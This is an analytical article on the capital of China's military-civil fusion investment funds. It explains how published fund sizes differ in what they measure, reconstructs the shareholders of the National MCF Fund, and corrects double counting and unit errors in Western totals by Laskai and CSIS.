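# How much capital China's military-civil fusion investment funds have

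## What the funds are and what their published sizes measure

China's military-civil fusion funds are investment funds that the central government, provinces, cities and state companies have set up since 2016. They buy stakes in firms whose technology, such as artificial intelligence, has both civilian and military uses. Their published sizes range from a few billion yuan for one city to hundreds of billions for all the funds together. Chinese documents use one word, 规模 ("size" or "scale"), for several different amounts, so two correct reports can give sizes for the same fund that differ by a factor of five.

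### Military-civil fusion and the turn to funds

Military-civil fusion (MCF, 军民融合) is China's policy of joining civilian and defence industry, research and resources. In the introduction to its translation of *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the policy as a two-way flow of technology and other resources. The founders of the People's Republic separated the arms industry from the civilian economy to preserve secrecy, as Cheung and Hagt (2020) recount in *China's Efforts in Civil-Military Integration*, and later leaders struggled to undo this. MCF is a response to that separation, and Xi Jinping put himself in direct charge of it.

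Cheung and Hagt also warn that the term MCF has no clear definition. People in China apply it to arms factories that make consumer goods, research programmes intended for both military and civilian use, private firms that supply the military, and a complete merger of the military and civilian economies, which remains an aspiration. A fund for satellites or chips may serve the same purpose as an MCF fund without being called one, so any total depends on which funds the compiler includes.

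*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) traces the state's choice of funds over grants to officials' disappointment with subsidies, which had led to waste and corruption. A professional manager with something to lose should choose projects better than a ministry does, and a fund can wait years for a return when most private investors will not. A fund also needs less public money. If outside investors supply 70 to 80 percent of the capital, which is the usual aim, a fund of 10 billion yuan costs its sponsor 2 to 3 billion. There were less deliberate reasons too. Between 2015 and 2018 Beijing restricted other kinds of local spending, and local officials copied one another.

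In September 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, backed equity funds that would combine state and non-state capital to restructure state enterprises, according to the magazine 国资报告 in *国企改革基金"上马快"更要"走得远"*. Several national funds followed in 2016, including the Guohua Fund, which state defence companies and banks started.

The State Council's General Office issued an opinion on MCF in the defence industry on 4 December 2017. According to the State Council's English summary (2017), which deals mainly with ownership, private capital could join the shareholding reform of defence companies, except in special fields such as strategic weapons, and eligible companies should list on the stock market. The opinion also provided for a national MCF investment fund for the defence industry and encouraged local governments and qualified institutions to set up their own, as Tsuchiya (土屋, 2026) reports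 in *中国の軍民融合発展戦略における基金制度と産業クラスター化*, a study of the funds and the industrial clusters around them. The National MCF Fund followed in December 2018. The opinion partly endorsed what provinces were already doing, since Sichuan had set up a fund in 2016.

### How a fund works

Most of these funds follow the model of the government guidance fund (政府引导基金), which recent official documents call a government investment fund. A government body founds the fund, announces how much it wants to raise, pays part of that from its budget and looks for other investors to supply the rest. Luong and colleagues note that the funds are usually limited partnerships. The general partner, which may be a state investment company or a private management firm, chooses the investments and runs the fund day to day. The limited partners contribute money and share the gains or losses. To attract other investors, the government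 body sometimes gives up its own interest payments or agrees to absorb their losses.

The official name for the outside money is "social capital" (社会资本), which misleads many foreign readers. CSET, which translated the 2025 rules for these funds (General Office of the State Council, 2025), explains that the term means any funding from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned enterprises and state-run banks as well as private investors. A fund can therefore raise four-fifths of its capital as "social capital" without any private investors. The source of the money doesn't change how much capital a fund has, but it matters a good deal to anyone who takes the figure as evidence of private enthusiasm for defence technology.

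The manager can buy shares in companies directly or put money into other funds, called sub-funds, which then choose the companies. A fund that invests through sub-funds is a fund of funds. Under the 2025 rules, sub-funds should in principle invest directly in companies, because too many layers of funds can defeat the policy's purpose.

Official categories leave it unclear which funds count as national. *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), a set of measures on where government funds should invest, applies the term only to funds with State Council approval and central budget money. The Guohua Fund operates nationally, but defence companies and banks founded it, so it does not clearly fit this definition.

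### Five measures of a fund's capital

**Target size** is the amount that the sponsors intend to raise, often over several phases. They usually publish it when they launch the fund, and newspapers repeat it. It is the easiest figure to find but the weakest evidence of how much money a fund has, because nobody needs to have committed any yet. Luong and colleagues found that guidance funds often raise much less than planned. They also use the phrase "registered target size" for targets that appear in fund registration documents, which is easy to mistake for registered capital.

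**Registered capital** is the total that a company's shareholders have promised to contribute. It appears on the business licence and in the public company register. It is a firmer commitment than a press announcement because named shareholders have bound themselves to contribute. But they may not yet have done so, and they may contribute land-use rights, patents or shares in other companies as well as cash. A partnership has no registered capital in this sense, and the nearest equivalent is the sum its partners have subscribed.

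**Paid-in capital** is the part of the promised capital that shareholders have handed over. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *公司登记管理实施办法* (2024), the current measures on company registration, require a limited-liability company to publish each shareholder's promised and paid amounts, with dates, within 20 working days through the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System. The company is responsible for the accuracy of the entry, and most companies need no auditor's certificate of the payment when they register. Fund managers must also update a fund's subscribed and paid-in size with the planning authorities every quarter, under the National Development and Reform Commission's *政府出资产业投资基金信用信息登记指引(试行)* (2017), guidelines for registering industry funds with government money. The state should therefore have this number for each registered fund, even if outsiders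 cannot find it. Paid-in capital can include money that sits uninvested in a bank for years.

**Invested capital** is the money that a fund has put into companies, projects or other funds. No single public register records it. Managers report new investments to the planning authorities each quarter, and outsiders piece together the amount from managers' statements and the disclosures of companies that received money. A payment into a sub-fund counts as invested even if the sub-fund has not yet bought anything. Under the 2017 guidelines, managers also report holdings of financial products, and a total that included those would overstate the amount that has gone to industry.

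**Money recovered on exit** is what a fund gets back when it sells a stake or a company buys it out. The manager reports this amount to the planning authorities too, and a sale of listed shares may also be publicly disclosed. The amount includes both the original investment and any profit, so a recovery of 1 billion yuan may be a large profit or a heavy loss, depending on what the stake cost. "Exit" can also mean that the government sells its own share in a fund to another investor, in which case the government recovers money but the fund keeps its investments.

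Under the General Office's 2025 rules, managers' fees for new funds should generally depend on paid-in capital or the amount actually invested. This removes the reward for announcing a large target and gives managers some reason to care about these firmer measures.

### How long shareholders have to pay

Shareholders used to have no fixed deadline for closing the gap between a company's registered and paid-in capital. The market regulator now singles out companies for review if their shareholders have 30 years or more to pay, which suggests how long some had given themselves. Under the revised Company Law, in force since 1 July 2024, shareholders of a limited-liability company must pay in full within five years of its founding, while founders of a joint-stock company must pay for their shares before it is established, according to China Justice Observer. If a limited-liability company later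 raises its registered capital, shareholders have five years to pay the increase.

The law also applies to older companies, but more leniently. A limited-liability company that registered by 30 June 2024 must shorten its payment timetable by 30 June 2027 if the timetable runs more than five years beyond 1 July 2027. Norton Rose Fulbright, in *China issues implementation rules on capitalisation requirements under the new company law*, calculates the resulting limit as 30 June 2032. A company whose timetable already ends before then need not change it. Older joint-stock companies have until 30 June 2027 to collect the full price of their shares.

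Phase one of the National MCF Fund is a limited-liability company founded in December 2018. Its shareholders could therefore take until mid-2032 to pay in their capital, more than 13 years after the founding, if its articles allow it. They might have even longer, because the Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of the Provisions of the State Council on Implementing the Registration* (2024) describes an exemption for older companies whose business involves national interests or major public interests. Such a company keeps its original timetable if a State Council department or a provincial government makes the case for it and the market regulator agrees. A fund for defence technology looks like a natural candidate, although the provision names no industries.

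The State Administration for Market Regulation also has registrars examine whether an older company's registered capital is genuine and reasonable if it is 1 billion yuan or more. Many MCF funds are well above that threshold. But the deadlines and the review apply only to companies, so they do not cover the many guidance funds that are limited partnerships.

### One fund, four sizes

Suppose a city announces an MCF fund of 10 billion yuan. It sets up a company for the fund, and the shareholders promise 6 billion. Three years later they have paid in 3 billion. The manager has invested 2 billion of this, half directly in companies and half in a sub-fund for drone makers. The remaining 1 billion is in the bank or has been spent on fees.

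A fund can have several published sizes, all of them correct. For example, the launch announcement may give 10 billion yuan, while the company register lists 6 billion, of which 3 billion has been paid in. The manager may say that the fund has invested 2 billion, but only 1 billion, a tenth of the announced size, is certain to have reached companies.

The sub-fund also publishes a size, which complicates adding up the funds' capital. Suppose it sought and raised 4 billion yuan, with 1 billion from the city's fund and 3 billion from other investors, all paid in, and has since invested 2 billion in drone makers. The table shows the result of adding the two funds together.

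| Measure (billion yuan) | City fund | Sub-fund | Simple sum | Sum without double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target size | 10 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Registered or subscribed capital | 6 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Paid-in capital | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Invested capital | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The simple sum is 1 billion too high in every row because it counts the city fund's payment to the sub-fund twice, once as the city fund's money and again as the sub-fund's. The error is small compared with a target of 14 billion, but it is a quarter of the 4 billion supposedly invested, and it grows with more layers of funds. Correcting it requires the sub-fund's list of investors, since we can't tell from the sub-fund's total size how much came from the city.

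Real funds overlap this way. Luong and colleagues quote a consulting firm's account of a Zhejiang provincial fund that planned to put 1 billion yuan into a new 10 billion yuan fund. Adding the full sizes of both funds would count that 1 billion twice. Tsuchiya also finds that guidance funds from Beijing and Jiangxi are shareholders in the National MCF Fund's second phase, so a total that includes both national and local funds can count the same money twice.

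Reinvesting the proceeds of sales can inflate even a single fund's investment total. If the city's fund sells shares it bought for 500 million yuan, receives 800 million, and spends that on new shares, its cumulative investment rises from 2 billion yuan to 2.8 billion, although its shareholders have paid in nothing more. An investment total is hard to interpret unless the manager states whether it includes reinvested money.

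### The unit trap

Chinese counts large sums in units of 亿, which means 100 million, so a fund of 100亿 yuan has a size of 10 billion yuan. Dividing the number before 亿 by ten gives the size in billions. A reader who takes 亿 for "billion" makes every fund ten times too large. A trillion is written 万亿, meaning ten thousand 亿. The currency also needs checking. At the rate of about seven yuan to the dollar that Luong and colleagues used, a fund of 100亿 yuan comes to about 1.4 billion dollars.

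## The registered capital of the national funds

The best evidence for the National MCF Fund's registered capital comes from its own filings. In June 2019 the fund bought 6.84 percent of Chujiang New Materials, a listed company in Anhui province. An investor that reaches 5 percent of a listed Chinese company has to publish a disclosure about itself. The fund's disclosure that month, *安徽楚江科技新材料股份有限公司简式权益变动报告书*, gives a registered capital of 56 billion yuan and lists all 31 of the fund's shareholders with their percentages. The fund accepted legal responsibility for the contents and made a copy of its business licence, which shows the registered capital, available for inspection.

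### Phase one and its shareholders

According to Tsuchiya, the Ministry of Finance and the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), which oversees the arms industry, launched the fund with the State Council's approval. SASTIND is not a shareholder, but the fund's head seems to have come from there. The disclosure names Long Hongshan as chairman and manager, and *Military-Civil Fusion*, Levesque's 2019 article in the journal *China Brief*, mentions a Long Hongshan who was SASTIND's chief engineer in December 2017.

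The fund's term runs from 24 December 2018 to 23 December 2028. Unless the shareholders extend it, the fund will close three and a half years before the mid-2032 deadline for paying in their capital. The fund needs its money much earlier than the law requires, because it has to buy stakes, wait for them to grow and sell them before it closes.

The Finance Ministry's 14.29 percent stake comes to 8 billion yuan. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), the aircraft maker Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) and Beijing Zhongwang Investment Development each hold 8.93 percent, or 5 billion yuan. All 31 stakes are round amounts in yuan, down to 50 million yuan for the smallest, and they add up to exactly 56 billion yuan. The total therefore looks like the sum of what each shareholder agreed to contribute, rather than a target the sponsors set and then tried to fill.

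The disclosure does not sort the shareholders into groups. The table does so by the parent company or government behind each one.

| Group | Shareholders and promised capital (billion yuan) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | Ministry of Finance 8 | 8.0 | 14.3% |
| Defence companies and institutes | CETC 5; AVIC 5; China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation 4; China National Nuclear Corporation 4; CSSC Investment Development 3; China South Industries, Aero Engine Corporation, Norinco, Aerospace Investment Holding and AVIC Capital 1 each; China Academy of Engineering Physics, China Electronics Corporation and China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation 0.5 each | 27.5 | 49.1% |
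| Local governments | Beijing's guidance fund 4; Beijing Cuiwei Group 3; Sichuan Development 1; Shandong New Kinetic Energy Fund Management 0.8; companies from Jilin, Fujian, Shanxi, Luoyang, Hunan, Hubei and Guangdong 0.5 each | 12.3 | 22.0% |
| Others | Beijing Zhongwang 5; Tus-Holdings 2; Bocom International Trust's asset manager 0.75; China Everbright Industry 0.3; Guangdong Fude Electronics 0.1; Huihua Fund Management 0.05 | 8.2 | 14.6% |
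| All 31 | | 56.0 | 100% |

Almost half of the capital comes from the defence industry, where one would also expect the fund to invest. The two shipbuilding groups promised 7 billion yuan between them, nearly as much as the Finance Ministry, and AVIC and its financial arm promised 6 billion. Beijing's guidance fund and Cuiwei, a state company from the district where the fund has its office, account for 7 billion of the 12.3 billion yuan of local money, while most provinces on the list promised 500 million each.

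The provincial finance department ultimately controls Shandong New Kinetic Energy Fund Management, according to the notes to its half-year accounts, 山东省新动能基金管理有限公司's *2025年1-6月合并财务报表附注* (2025). The company's name, like those of some other local shareholders, suggests a private fund manager. The notes list its registered capital and paid-in capital as 20 billion yuan each, while the National MCF Fund's disclosure gives only the registered amount.

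Private capital is a small part of the total. Beijing Zhongwang shares its name with the Zhongwang group, a private aluminium producer, and is probably the only large private shareholder. Its 5 billion yuan is 9 percent of the fund. Tus-Holdings, which grew out of Tsinghua University's science park, has had both state and private owners, and the disclosure does not show who owns Guangdong Fude or Huihua. Counting these three as wholly private would bring the private total to 7.15 billion yuan, or 13 percent. A little more private money may come indirectly from outside investors in the state companies, but the state still controls at least 87 percent of the promised capital. Well over half of the fund is nonetheless officially "social capital", because the term includes the defence companies' money.

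### 56 billion or 51 billion

Tsuchiya gives a different registered capital for the same company, 51 billion yuan, which he takes from the national company register. He also found a figure of 56 billion yuan in a Ministry of Commerce report on investment promotion, and he treats it as a local tally of the amount of the fund established in Beijing's Haidian district. He attributes the difference to a local government and the company register counting different things.

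That can't be the whole explanation, because the fund itself gave its registered capital as 56 billion in three disclosures. After the first, in 2019, it repeated the figure, with the same 31 shareholders and percentages, in December 2020, after selling some of its Chujiang shares, and in September 2021, when its stake fell just below 5 percent. The fund may have copied the shareholder table in the later filings from the 2019 one, since nothing in it changed in over two years. But it revised other parts of the 2021 filing, and both later filings again listed its business licence among the documents open to inspection. The Haidian tally and the registered capital were most likely the same 56 billion.

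Timing better explains the difference. The web address of the register entry that Tsuchiya cites ends in what appears to be a timestamp from late August 2025. If so, the register showed 51 billion yuan almost four years after the fund last reported 56 billion in these filings. The simplest explanation is that the shareholders reduced the registered capital by 5 billion yuan between September 2021 and August 2025. But Tsuchiya does not mention a reduction, and the register entry or his reading of it could also be wrong.

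The size of the missing amount, 5 billion, is little evidence of which shareholder withdrew, if any did. Beijing Zhongwang, AVIC and CETC each had a stake of exactly 5 billion, and the stakes of Cuiwei and Tus-Holdings together equal the same amount. So many of the stakes are whole billions that dozens of combinations add up to 5 billion. The shareholders could also have all reduced their commitments in proportion, without anyone leaving.

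The Wire China, a business magazine, reported in September 2024 that the fund's largest recorded shareholders were the Finance Ministry, CETC and AVIC. The 2019 list showed Beijing Zhongwang with as large a holding as CETC and AVIC and placed it above both, so a reporter using that list would have had some reason to name it. Its absence from the report is consistent with Zhongwang having left the fund, while the inclusion of CETC and AVIC makes it unlikely that either had fully withdrawn by then. But the magazine was writing about the state's role in the fund and may have named only the three best-known state shareholders, so the cause of the gap remains uncertain.

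A newer list of shareholders would probably settle it. If Zhongwang left and no other shareholder changed its commitment, the Finance Ministry's share would rise from 14.29 to 15.69 percent, and CETC and AVIC would have 9.80 percent each. If Cuiwei and Tus-Holdings left instead, the ministry's share would rise by the same amount, but Zhongwang would still be listed, with 9.80 percent. If all the shareholders cut their commitments proportionally, the percentages would stay as they were in 2019. The fund still held 8.96 percent of another listed company, 杰赛科技, in September 2021, so a later filing about that stake might include such a list.

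The answer matters more for the private share than for the fund's size. Without Zhongwang, private shareholders would hold at most about 4 percent of the remaining 51 billion yuan. The effect on the money available to the fund is harder to judge, because the register would show the same change from 56 to 51 billion however the reduction was made. A company can reduce its registered capital by cancelling a contribution that a shareholder promised but never paid, in which case no cash leaves the company, or by returning money it had already received.

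### Phase two

The second phase followed in 2025 as a new fund with its own capital. Tsuchiya puts its registered capital at 59.6 billion yuan, citing Chinese financial press reports from March 2025. That is 3.6 billion yuan more than the figure in phase one's own filings and 8.6 billion more than the later register figure for phase one.

The Finance Ministry is again the largest shareholder. Besides the guidance funds of Beijing and Jiangxi, Tsuchiya names seven state groups: China National Nuclear Corporation, China State Shipbuilding, China South Industries, the two main space and missile groups, CETC and China Electronics Corporation. Most of these groups also invested in phase one, directly or through a subsidiary, while Jiangxi is a new investor. Tsuchiya does not name AVIC, but he lists the shareholders only as examples, so AVIC may still have invested. He mentions no private shareholder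 and gives no percentages, so a breakdown like the one for phase one is not possible.

The paid-in capital of phase two is not publicly known. If phase two is a limited-liability company like phase one, its shareholders have until 2030 to pay, so at the end of 2026 they could have paid only a small part of the 59.6 billion yuan and still be on schedule. There is no sign that the registered amount has changed since the founding. Tsuchiya repeats the figure in March 2026, although his sources for it were already a year old.

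The two phases are easy to confuse because writers often call both "the fund". While discussing phase two, Tsuchiya writes that the fund became a strategic shareholder in an AVIC subsidiary. But the reports he cites are from May 2023, nearly two years before phase two existed, so the money must have come from phase one.

The two phases have a combined registered capital of 115.6 billion yuan if phase one is counted at the 56 billion in its filings, or 110.6 billion if it is counted at the 51 billion in the register. If the register entry is right, the lower figure is the better estimate for today, and it comes to about 16 billion dollars at seven yuan to the dollar. Both totals combine what shareholders promised to two companies founded more than six years apart. The fund never had all of this money to spend at one time, and phase one is due to close in 2028, possibly before phase two's shareholders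 have finished paying.

Any total that also includes local funds would count some of this money twice. Local governments' companies and funds promised 12.3 billion yuan to phase one, 4 billion of it from Beijing's guidance fund. For phase two, nobody can calculate the overlap without the percentages.

### The Guohua Fund

The Guohua Fund is separate from the National MCF Fund and predates both of its phases. Aerospace Investment Holding, the investment arm of China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, started it in 2016 with other defence groups and several financial institutions. Its published size is 30.2 billion yuan. Tsuchiya takes this figure from a September 2016 SASTIND notice, where it is labelled the size of the first phase (首期规模). It is therefore not registered capital and should not simply be added to the National MCF Fund's 110.6 or 115.6 billion yuan.

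Investors had made firm commitments for at least part of this capital. Industrial Bank, one of the fund's founding investors, announced in *IB Participated in Establishing Military-Civilian Integration Fund* that it had subscribed 5 billion yuan, about a sixth of the total, and described itself as one of the largest investors. Financial institutions thus have a much bigger role in this fund than in phase one of the National MCF Fund, where the two shareholders from state financial groups together promised barely 1 billion yuan.

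The Guohua Fund also had a somewhat different purpose. Industrial Bank lists the restructuring of defence companies and institutes, major weapons projects, MCF projects and "military asset securitization", meaning the transfer of defence businesses into publicly listed companies. The magazine 国资报告 accordingly covered the fund in a series on the "national-level" funds set up in 2016 to reform state enterprises. That label may partly explain why later writers took it for the state's central MCF fund.

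In October 2019, for example, Levesque cited a "$4.8 billion Central Military-Civil Fusion Fund" as one of the funds behind the policy. This appears to be the Guohua Fund, though a reader would naturally take it for the National MCF Fund, which was then ten months old. The Chinese name he prints beside it, 国华军民融合发展基金, is a slightly shortened form of the Guohua Fund's name, and his source is a news report of 7 September 2016, more than two years before the National MCF Fund existed. The amount also fits, since the Guohua Fund's 30.2 billion yuan is worth $4.8 billion at about 6.3 yuan to the dollar, roughly the exchange rate of early 2018. The National MCF Fund's 56 billion yuan would have been worth almost $9 billion at that rate, so taking Levesque's figure for its capital understates it by almost half.

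The two funds are easy to confuse because their Chinese names are so similar. The National MCF Fund is 国家军民融合产业投资基金, and the Guohua Fund is 国华军民融合产业发展基金. The names differ in the second character and in one later word, which is "investment" (投资) for the National MCF Fund and "development" (发展) for the Guohua Fund. 国家 means "national", while 国华 is a proper name that combines the characters for "country" and "China", and a translator can easily turn it into "national" or "central". The funds also share some backers. Aerospace Investment Holding, China National Nuclear Corporation and Norinco helped to found the Guohua Fund and later became shareholders in phase one of the National MCF Fund.

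| Fund | Founded | Published size (billion yuan) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guohua Fund | 2016 | 30.2 | Size of the first phase |
| National MCF Fund, phase one | December 2018 | 56 in its filings of 2019 to 2021; 51 in the register, probably in 2025 | Registered capital |
| National MCF Fund, phase two | 2025 | 59.6 | Registered capital, as the press reported it |

The Wire China found that at least 18 listed companies have since removed the characters for "military-civil fusion" from the National MCF Fund's name in their shareholder reports or replaced them with asterisks. The remaining characters read "National Industry Investment Fund", and no company with that name is registered in China. A search of shareholder reports for the fund's full name will miss these entries.

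## The announced sizes of local funds and the totals built on them

Sichuan announced a fund in August 2016, more than two years before the National MCF Fund, and several other provinces and cities had done the same by April 2018. The published sizes of these local funds come mostly from launch notices and press reports, which seldom specify what the amount measures.

The best-known early list appears in *In Drive for Tech Independence, Xi Doubles Down on Civil-Military Fusion*, a 2018 Jamestown Foundation article by Lorand Laskai, then at the Council on Foreign Relations. He lists seven funds, five of them local. The figures for Sichuan and Shanghai come from Tsuchiya, and the figure for Tianjin comes from China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds*.

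| Fund | Date | Published size (billion yuan) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | August 2016 | 10 | Size in a SASTIND notice |
| Mianyang (Sichuan) | September 2016 | 2 | Size in an online private-equity database |
| Shaanxi | December 2016 | 10 | Size in a web article |
| Xi'an electronics and aerospace fund (Shaanxi) | December 2016 | 1.5 | Size in the same web article |
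| Foshan (Guangdong) | September 2017 | 200 according to Laskai; 10 according to the city's news site | Uncertain; the fund was still a plan in August 2018 |
| Shanghai | November 2017 | 4 | Size of the first phase |
| Chengdu (Sichuan) | April 2018 | 5 | Size in a city newspaper |
| Tianjin intelligent manufacturing fund | May 2018 | 10 | Planned size; MCF is one of five fields |

None of these figures is evidence of paid-in capital. The Shanghai figure covers only a first phase, so the full target may be higher. The two Xi'an funds may overlap, since Laskai found both in the same article and dates both to the same month. If the smaller fund is a sub-fund of the larger, the table counts up to 1.5 billion yuan twice. The table is also incomplete, since Tsuchiya mentions MCF funds in Shandong and in Shanxi, Shaanxi's neighbour, but gives no size for either.

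### Foshan's 200 billion yuan

The fund in Foshan, a manufacturing city near Guangzhou, makes up 200 billion of the 218.5 billion yuan in Laskai's five local funds, so the local total depends almost entirely on whether that number is right. His source is an article of 17 September 2017 on the Chinese news site ce.cn. It is unconfirmed whether the amount in the article was 2000亿 (200 billion) or 200亿 (20 billion).

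The city's publicity suggests a much smaller fund. Foshan News' *Foshan promotes its military-civilian industry in Beijing* (2018) reported in August 2018 that a 10 billion yuan MCF investment fund would "be set up soon". If this is the same fund, Laskai's founding date of September 2017 is also wrong, and is probably the date of an announcement.

Laskai's figure of 200 billion yuan would also have been out of proportion to the project the fund served. In September 2017 Foshan signed an agreement for an MCF demonstration zone of about 95 square kilometres, with a first-phase investment of 60 billion yuan, less than a third of Laskai's figure, according to Foshan News' *Foshan Military-civil Integrated Industrial Park is unveiled* (2018). A fund of 200 billion yuan would have been as large as the national venture capital fund for central state firms that China launched in August 2016 with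 a large state bank among its backers. It would also have been twenty times the average local guidance fund, which Levesque put at 10 billion yuan in testimony to a US congressional commission, *Beijing Crafting a 21st Century Industrial Policy* (2019).

The 200 billion figure may not be a slip with 亿. Laskai correctly converted the Guohua Fund's 302亿 to 30.2 billion, so he knew the unit. He also noticed the size of Foshan's fund, since he cited it as an MCF fund that could rival China's national semiconductor fund "at least on paper". And correcting the supposed slip gives 20 billion, which still doesn't match the city's 10 billion. The city's 10 billion could be a first phase or a reduced plan, or the English-language news site could have made a conversion error. The ce.cn article might also have given 200 billion as the investment that Foshan hoped to attract to the whole zone.

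The 10 billion yuan figure is the better one to use for now because it is more recent and comes from the city's own news site, although the fund did not yet exist at the time.

### The total of 362 billion yuan

The seven funds Laskai lists total 362 billion yuan, which he converts to $56.85 billion. The Foshan fund and the second largest, a 113.9 billion yuan innovation fund for central state enterprises, account for 87 percent of that total.

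OpenGov Asia's *Chinese state-owned enterprises form USD 22 billion fund* gives the innovation fund's planned size as 150 billion yuan, of which investors had pledged 113.9 billion for a first phase. Laskai used the pledged amount, which is the firmer figure. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the main contractor for the space programme, set up the fund with other central state firms, and the fund's aims include MCF. But it also covers high-speed rail, clean energy, medicine and the power grid, and its sponsors include a train maker and several banks. Some of its money may well go to dual-use technology, but counting all of it as MCF capital is hard to justify.

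The next table recalculates the total with and without this fund, and with different sizes for Foshan.

| Funds counted (billion yuan) | Foshan at 200 | Foshan at 20 | Foshan at 10 | Without Foshan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Laskai's funds | 362.6 | 182.6 | 172.6 | 162.6 |
| Without the central enterprises' innovation fund | 248.7 | 68.7 | 58.7 | 48.7 |
| Local funds only | 218.5 | 38.5 | 28.5 | 18.5 |

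Without the two big entries, about 49 billion yuan remains. The first phase of the Guohua Fund accounts for 30.2 billion of that, and the other four local funds total 18.5 billion.

Laskai also left out Sichuan's 10 billion fund and Shanghai's 4 billion fund, though both predate his article. He mentions an MCF fund of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, but could not find its size. Including Sichuan and Shanghai would raise the local total from 18.5 billion to 32.5 billion, but the omitted funds do little to support the 362 billion figure.

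Laskai warned analysts not to "read too much into the stated capitalization" and thought it mattered more how the funds would use their money. He offered the total as a sign that MCF was becoming a nationwide effort comparable to the semiconductor push. The spread of funds across several provinces supports the claim that the effort was becoming nationwide, even without Foshan, but the comparison with semiconductors depends much more on the two large entries.

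### The CSIS total of $73 billion

A larger survey followed in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Funds*, by Audrey Fritz and Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The paper is undated, but they wrote it probably in 2019 and no earlier, since they refer to a report they published in November 2018 and to a recent update with subsidy figures for all of 2018.

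Fritz and Kennedy found 42 MCF funds, 2 of them national, 27 created by localities and 13 by companies. They put the combined size at $73 billion at least (about 510 billion yuan at seven yuan to the dollar), and call this "highly conservative" because they did not cover every province and some funds do not publish their size.

Both reasons show that the list is missing funds, but not that the listed funds have as much money as their published sizes suggest. Levesque gives the same caveat about a much larger total, the 10.3 trillion yuan for all government guidance funds in mid-2018, which he describes as their fundraising scope and "not actual capital flows". Lim (2021), in *Can "China Model" Compete?*, likewise finds that many of the government-led funds on which MCF relies have missed their targets.

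One error inflates the total and the other lowers it, and nobody has measured either well enough to know which is larger. If the 42 funds obtained half of their published sizes, they would have $36.5 billion, and the funds missing from the list would need to have another $36.5 billion for the true amount to reach $73 billion. The CSIS figure is better evidence of what sponsors had announced than of what the funds had to spend.

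Fritz and Kennedy add that total spending on MCF is probably several times the $73 billion. That may be true, since the state also pays for MCF through subsidies and other channels, but total spending is different from the funds' capital. Fritz and Kennedy also take rising investment by enterprises as a sign that the private sector expects a return, but "enterprises" includes state companies, which dominate phase one of the National MCF Fund.

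### The $21.2 billion fund in Jilin

The $73 billion total is a minimum for announced capital only if the individual entries are right, and the largest entry looks odd. Fritz and Kennedy's map of the funds by province shows a $21.2 billion fund in Jilin, in the north-east, which accounts for 29 percent of the total for all 42 funds. They report that Huihua Fund Management manages it and that AVIC Capital, AVIC's financial arm, invested $7 billion. Jilin also has an aerospace information fund of unknown size. Fritz and Kennedy infer from the two funds that the province is heavily involved in aerospace, although they concede that the distribution across provinces "does not look rational".

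At seven yuan to the dollar, the larger fund would have about 148 billion yuan, more than two and a half times the registered capital of phase one of the National MCF Fund. The larger fund could be the national fund itself, assigned to Jilin by mistake.

Huihua is the main reason to think so. It is the smallest shareholder in phase one, with 50 million yuan, or 0.09 percent, and management companies often take a token stake of this kind in the funds they run. AVIC Capital and a company from Jilin are also shareholders, and the Jilin company's stake might explain why the fund is listed under that province. Laskai's list similarly places the Guohua Fund, a national fund, in Guangzhou, while Industrial Bank reported that it was set up in Beijing.

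The amounts fit less well. AVIC Capital promised 1 billion yuan to phase one, while $7 billion is about 49 billion yuan. But its parent, AVIC, promised 5 billion yuan, which Chinese documents write as 50亿. Misreading that as 50 billion yuan would give about $7 billion. The contribution would therefore match the national fund if the compilers confused AVIC with its subsidiary and also misread the unit.

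The size of the whole fund is harder to explain because it is too large for phase one, which has 56 billion yuan. It could be a target for several phases, but no such target has been confirmed. If the compilers made the same tenfold error with the total, the fund would have about 15 billion yuan, which is too little for the national fund but plausible for a large provincial one. Huihua may both manage a fund in Jilin and hold a stake in the national one.

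It is still unclear which fund this is. AVIC Capital was a listed company, and an investor announcement about its contribution would probably answer the question, since it should include the names of the fund and its manager, and the amount. Until someone finds such an announcement, the CSIS total could be any of the following.

| What the Jilin entry is | CSIS total (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
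| A provincial fund of the stated size | 73.0 |
| The National MCF Fund, which CSIS had not otherwise counted, at its registered capital of 56 billion yuan | 59.8 |
| A provincial fund at a tenth of the stated size | 53.9 |
| The National MCF Fund, which CSIS had already counted among its two national funds | 51.8 |

### Local money inside other funds

Several provinces with their own MCF funds, including Sichuan, Shandong and Jilin, also promised money to phase one of the National MCF Fund through their companies. Some ways of adding up the funds count this money twice. Sichuan Development promised 1 billion yuan and appears to have invested in the national fund directly. If it did, adding Sichuan's 10 billion yuan fund to the national fund's 56 billion correctly gives 66 billion. But adding Sichuan's total MCF commitments of 11 billion to the national fund gives 67 billion, because Sichuan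 Development's 1 billion is counted twice. The risk is greater in Shandong, because the province's shareholder in the national fund is itself a fund manager. Counting all 20 billion yuan of its registered capital as Shandong's fund money and then adding the national fund counts the company's 800 million yuan stake twice.

The overlap can't exceed the 12.3 billion yuan of local money in phase one. That amount would hardly change Laskai's 362 billion yuan, but it is large compared with the 32.5 billion yuan in the six local MCF funds whose sizes are not in dispute.

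Funds that companies create can overlap with local ones in the same way. Gelonghui's *中航科工(02357.HK)拟参与成立航空产业股权投资基金* (2019) describes an aviation fund that AVIC and several subsidiaries agreed to set up in July 2019 with 4 billion yuan in subscribed capital. AVIC's side promised only 41.25 percent of the capital, while an investment fund from Guangde, in Anhui province, promised half and an investor from the city of Zhenjiang promised the remaining 8.75 percent. For a year the managing partner could also admit a "fusion fund" (融合基金), possibly the National MCF Fund, as long as total subscriptions stayed within 10 billion yuan. A list with separate entries for local, company and national funds could therefore include parts of this fund under all three.

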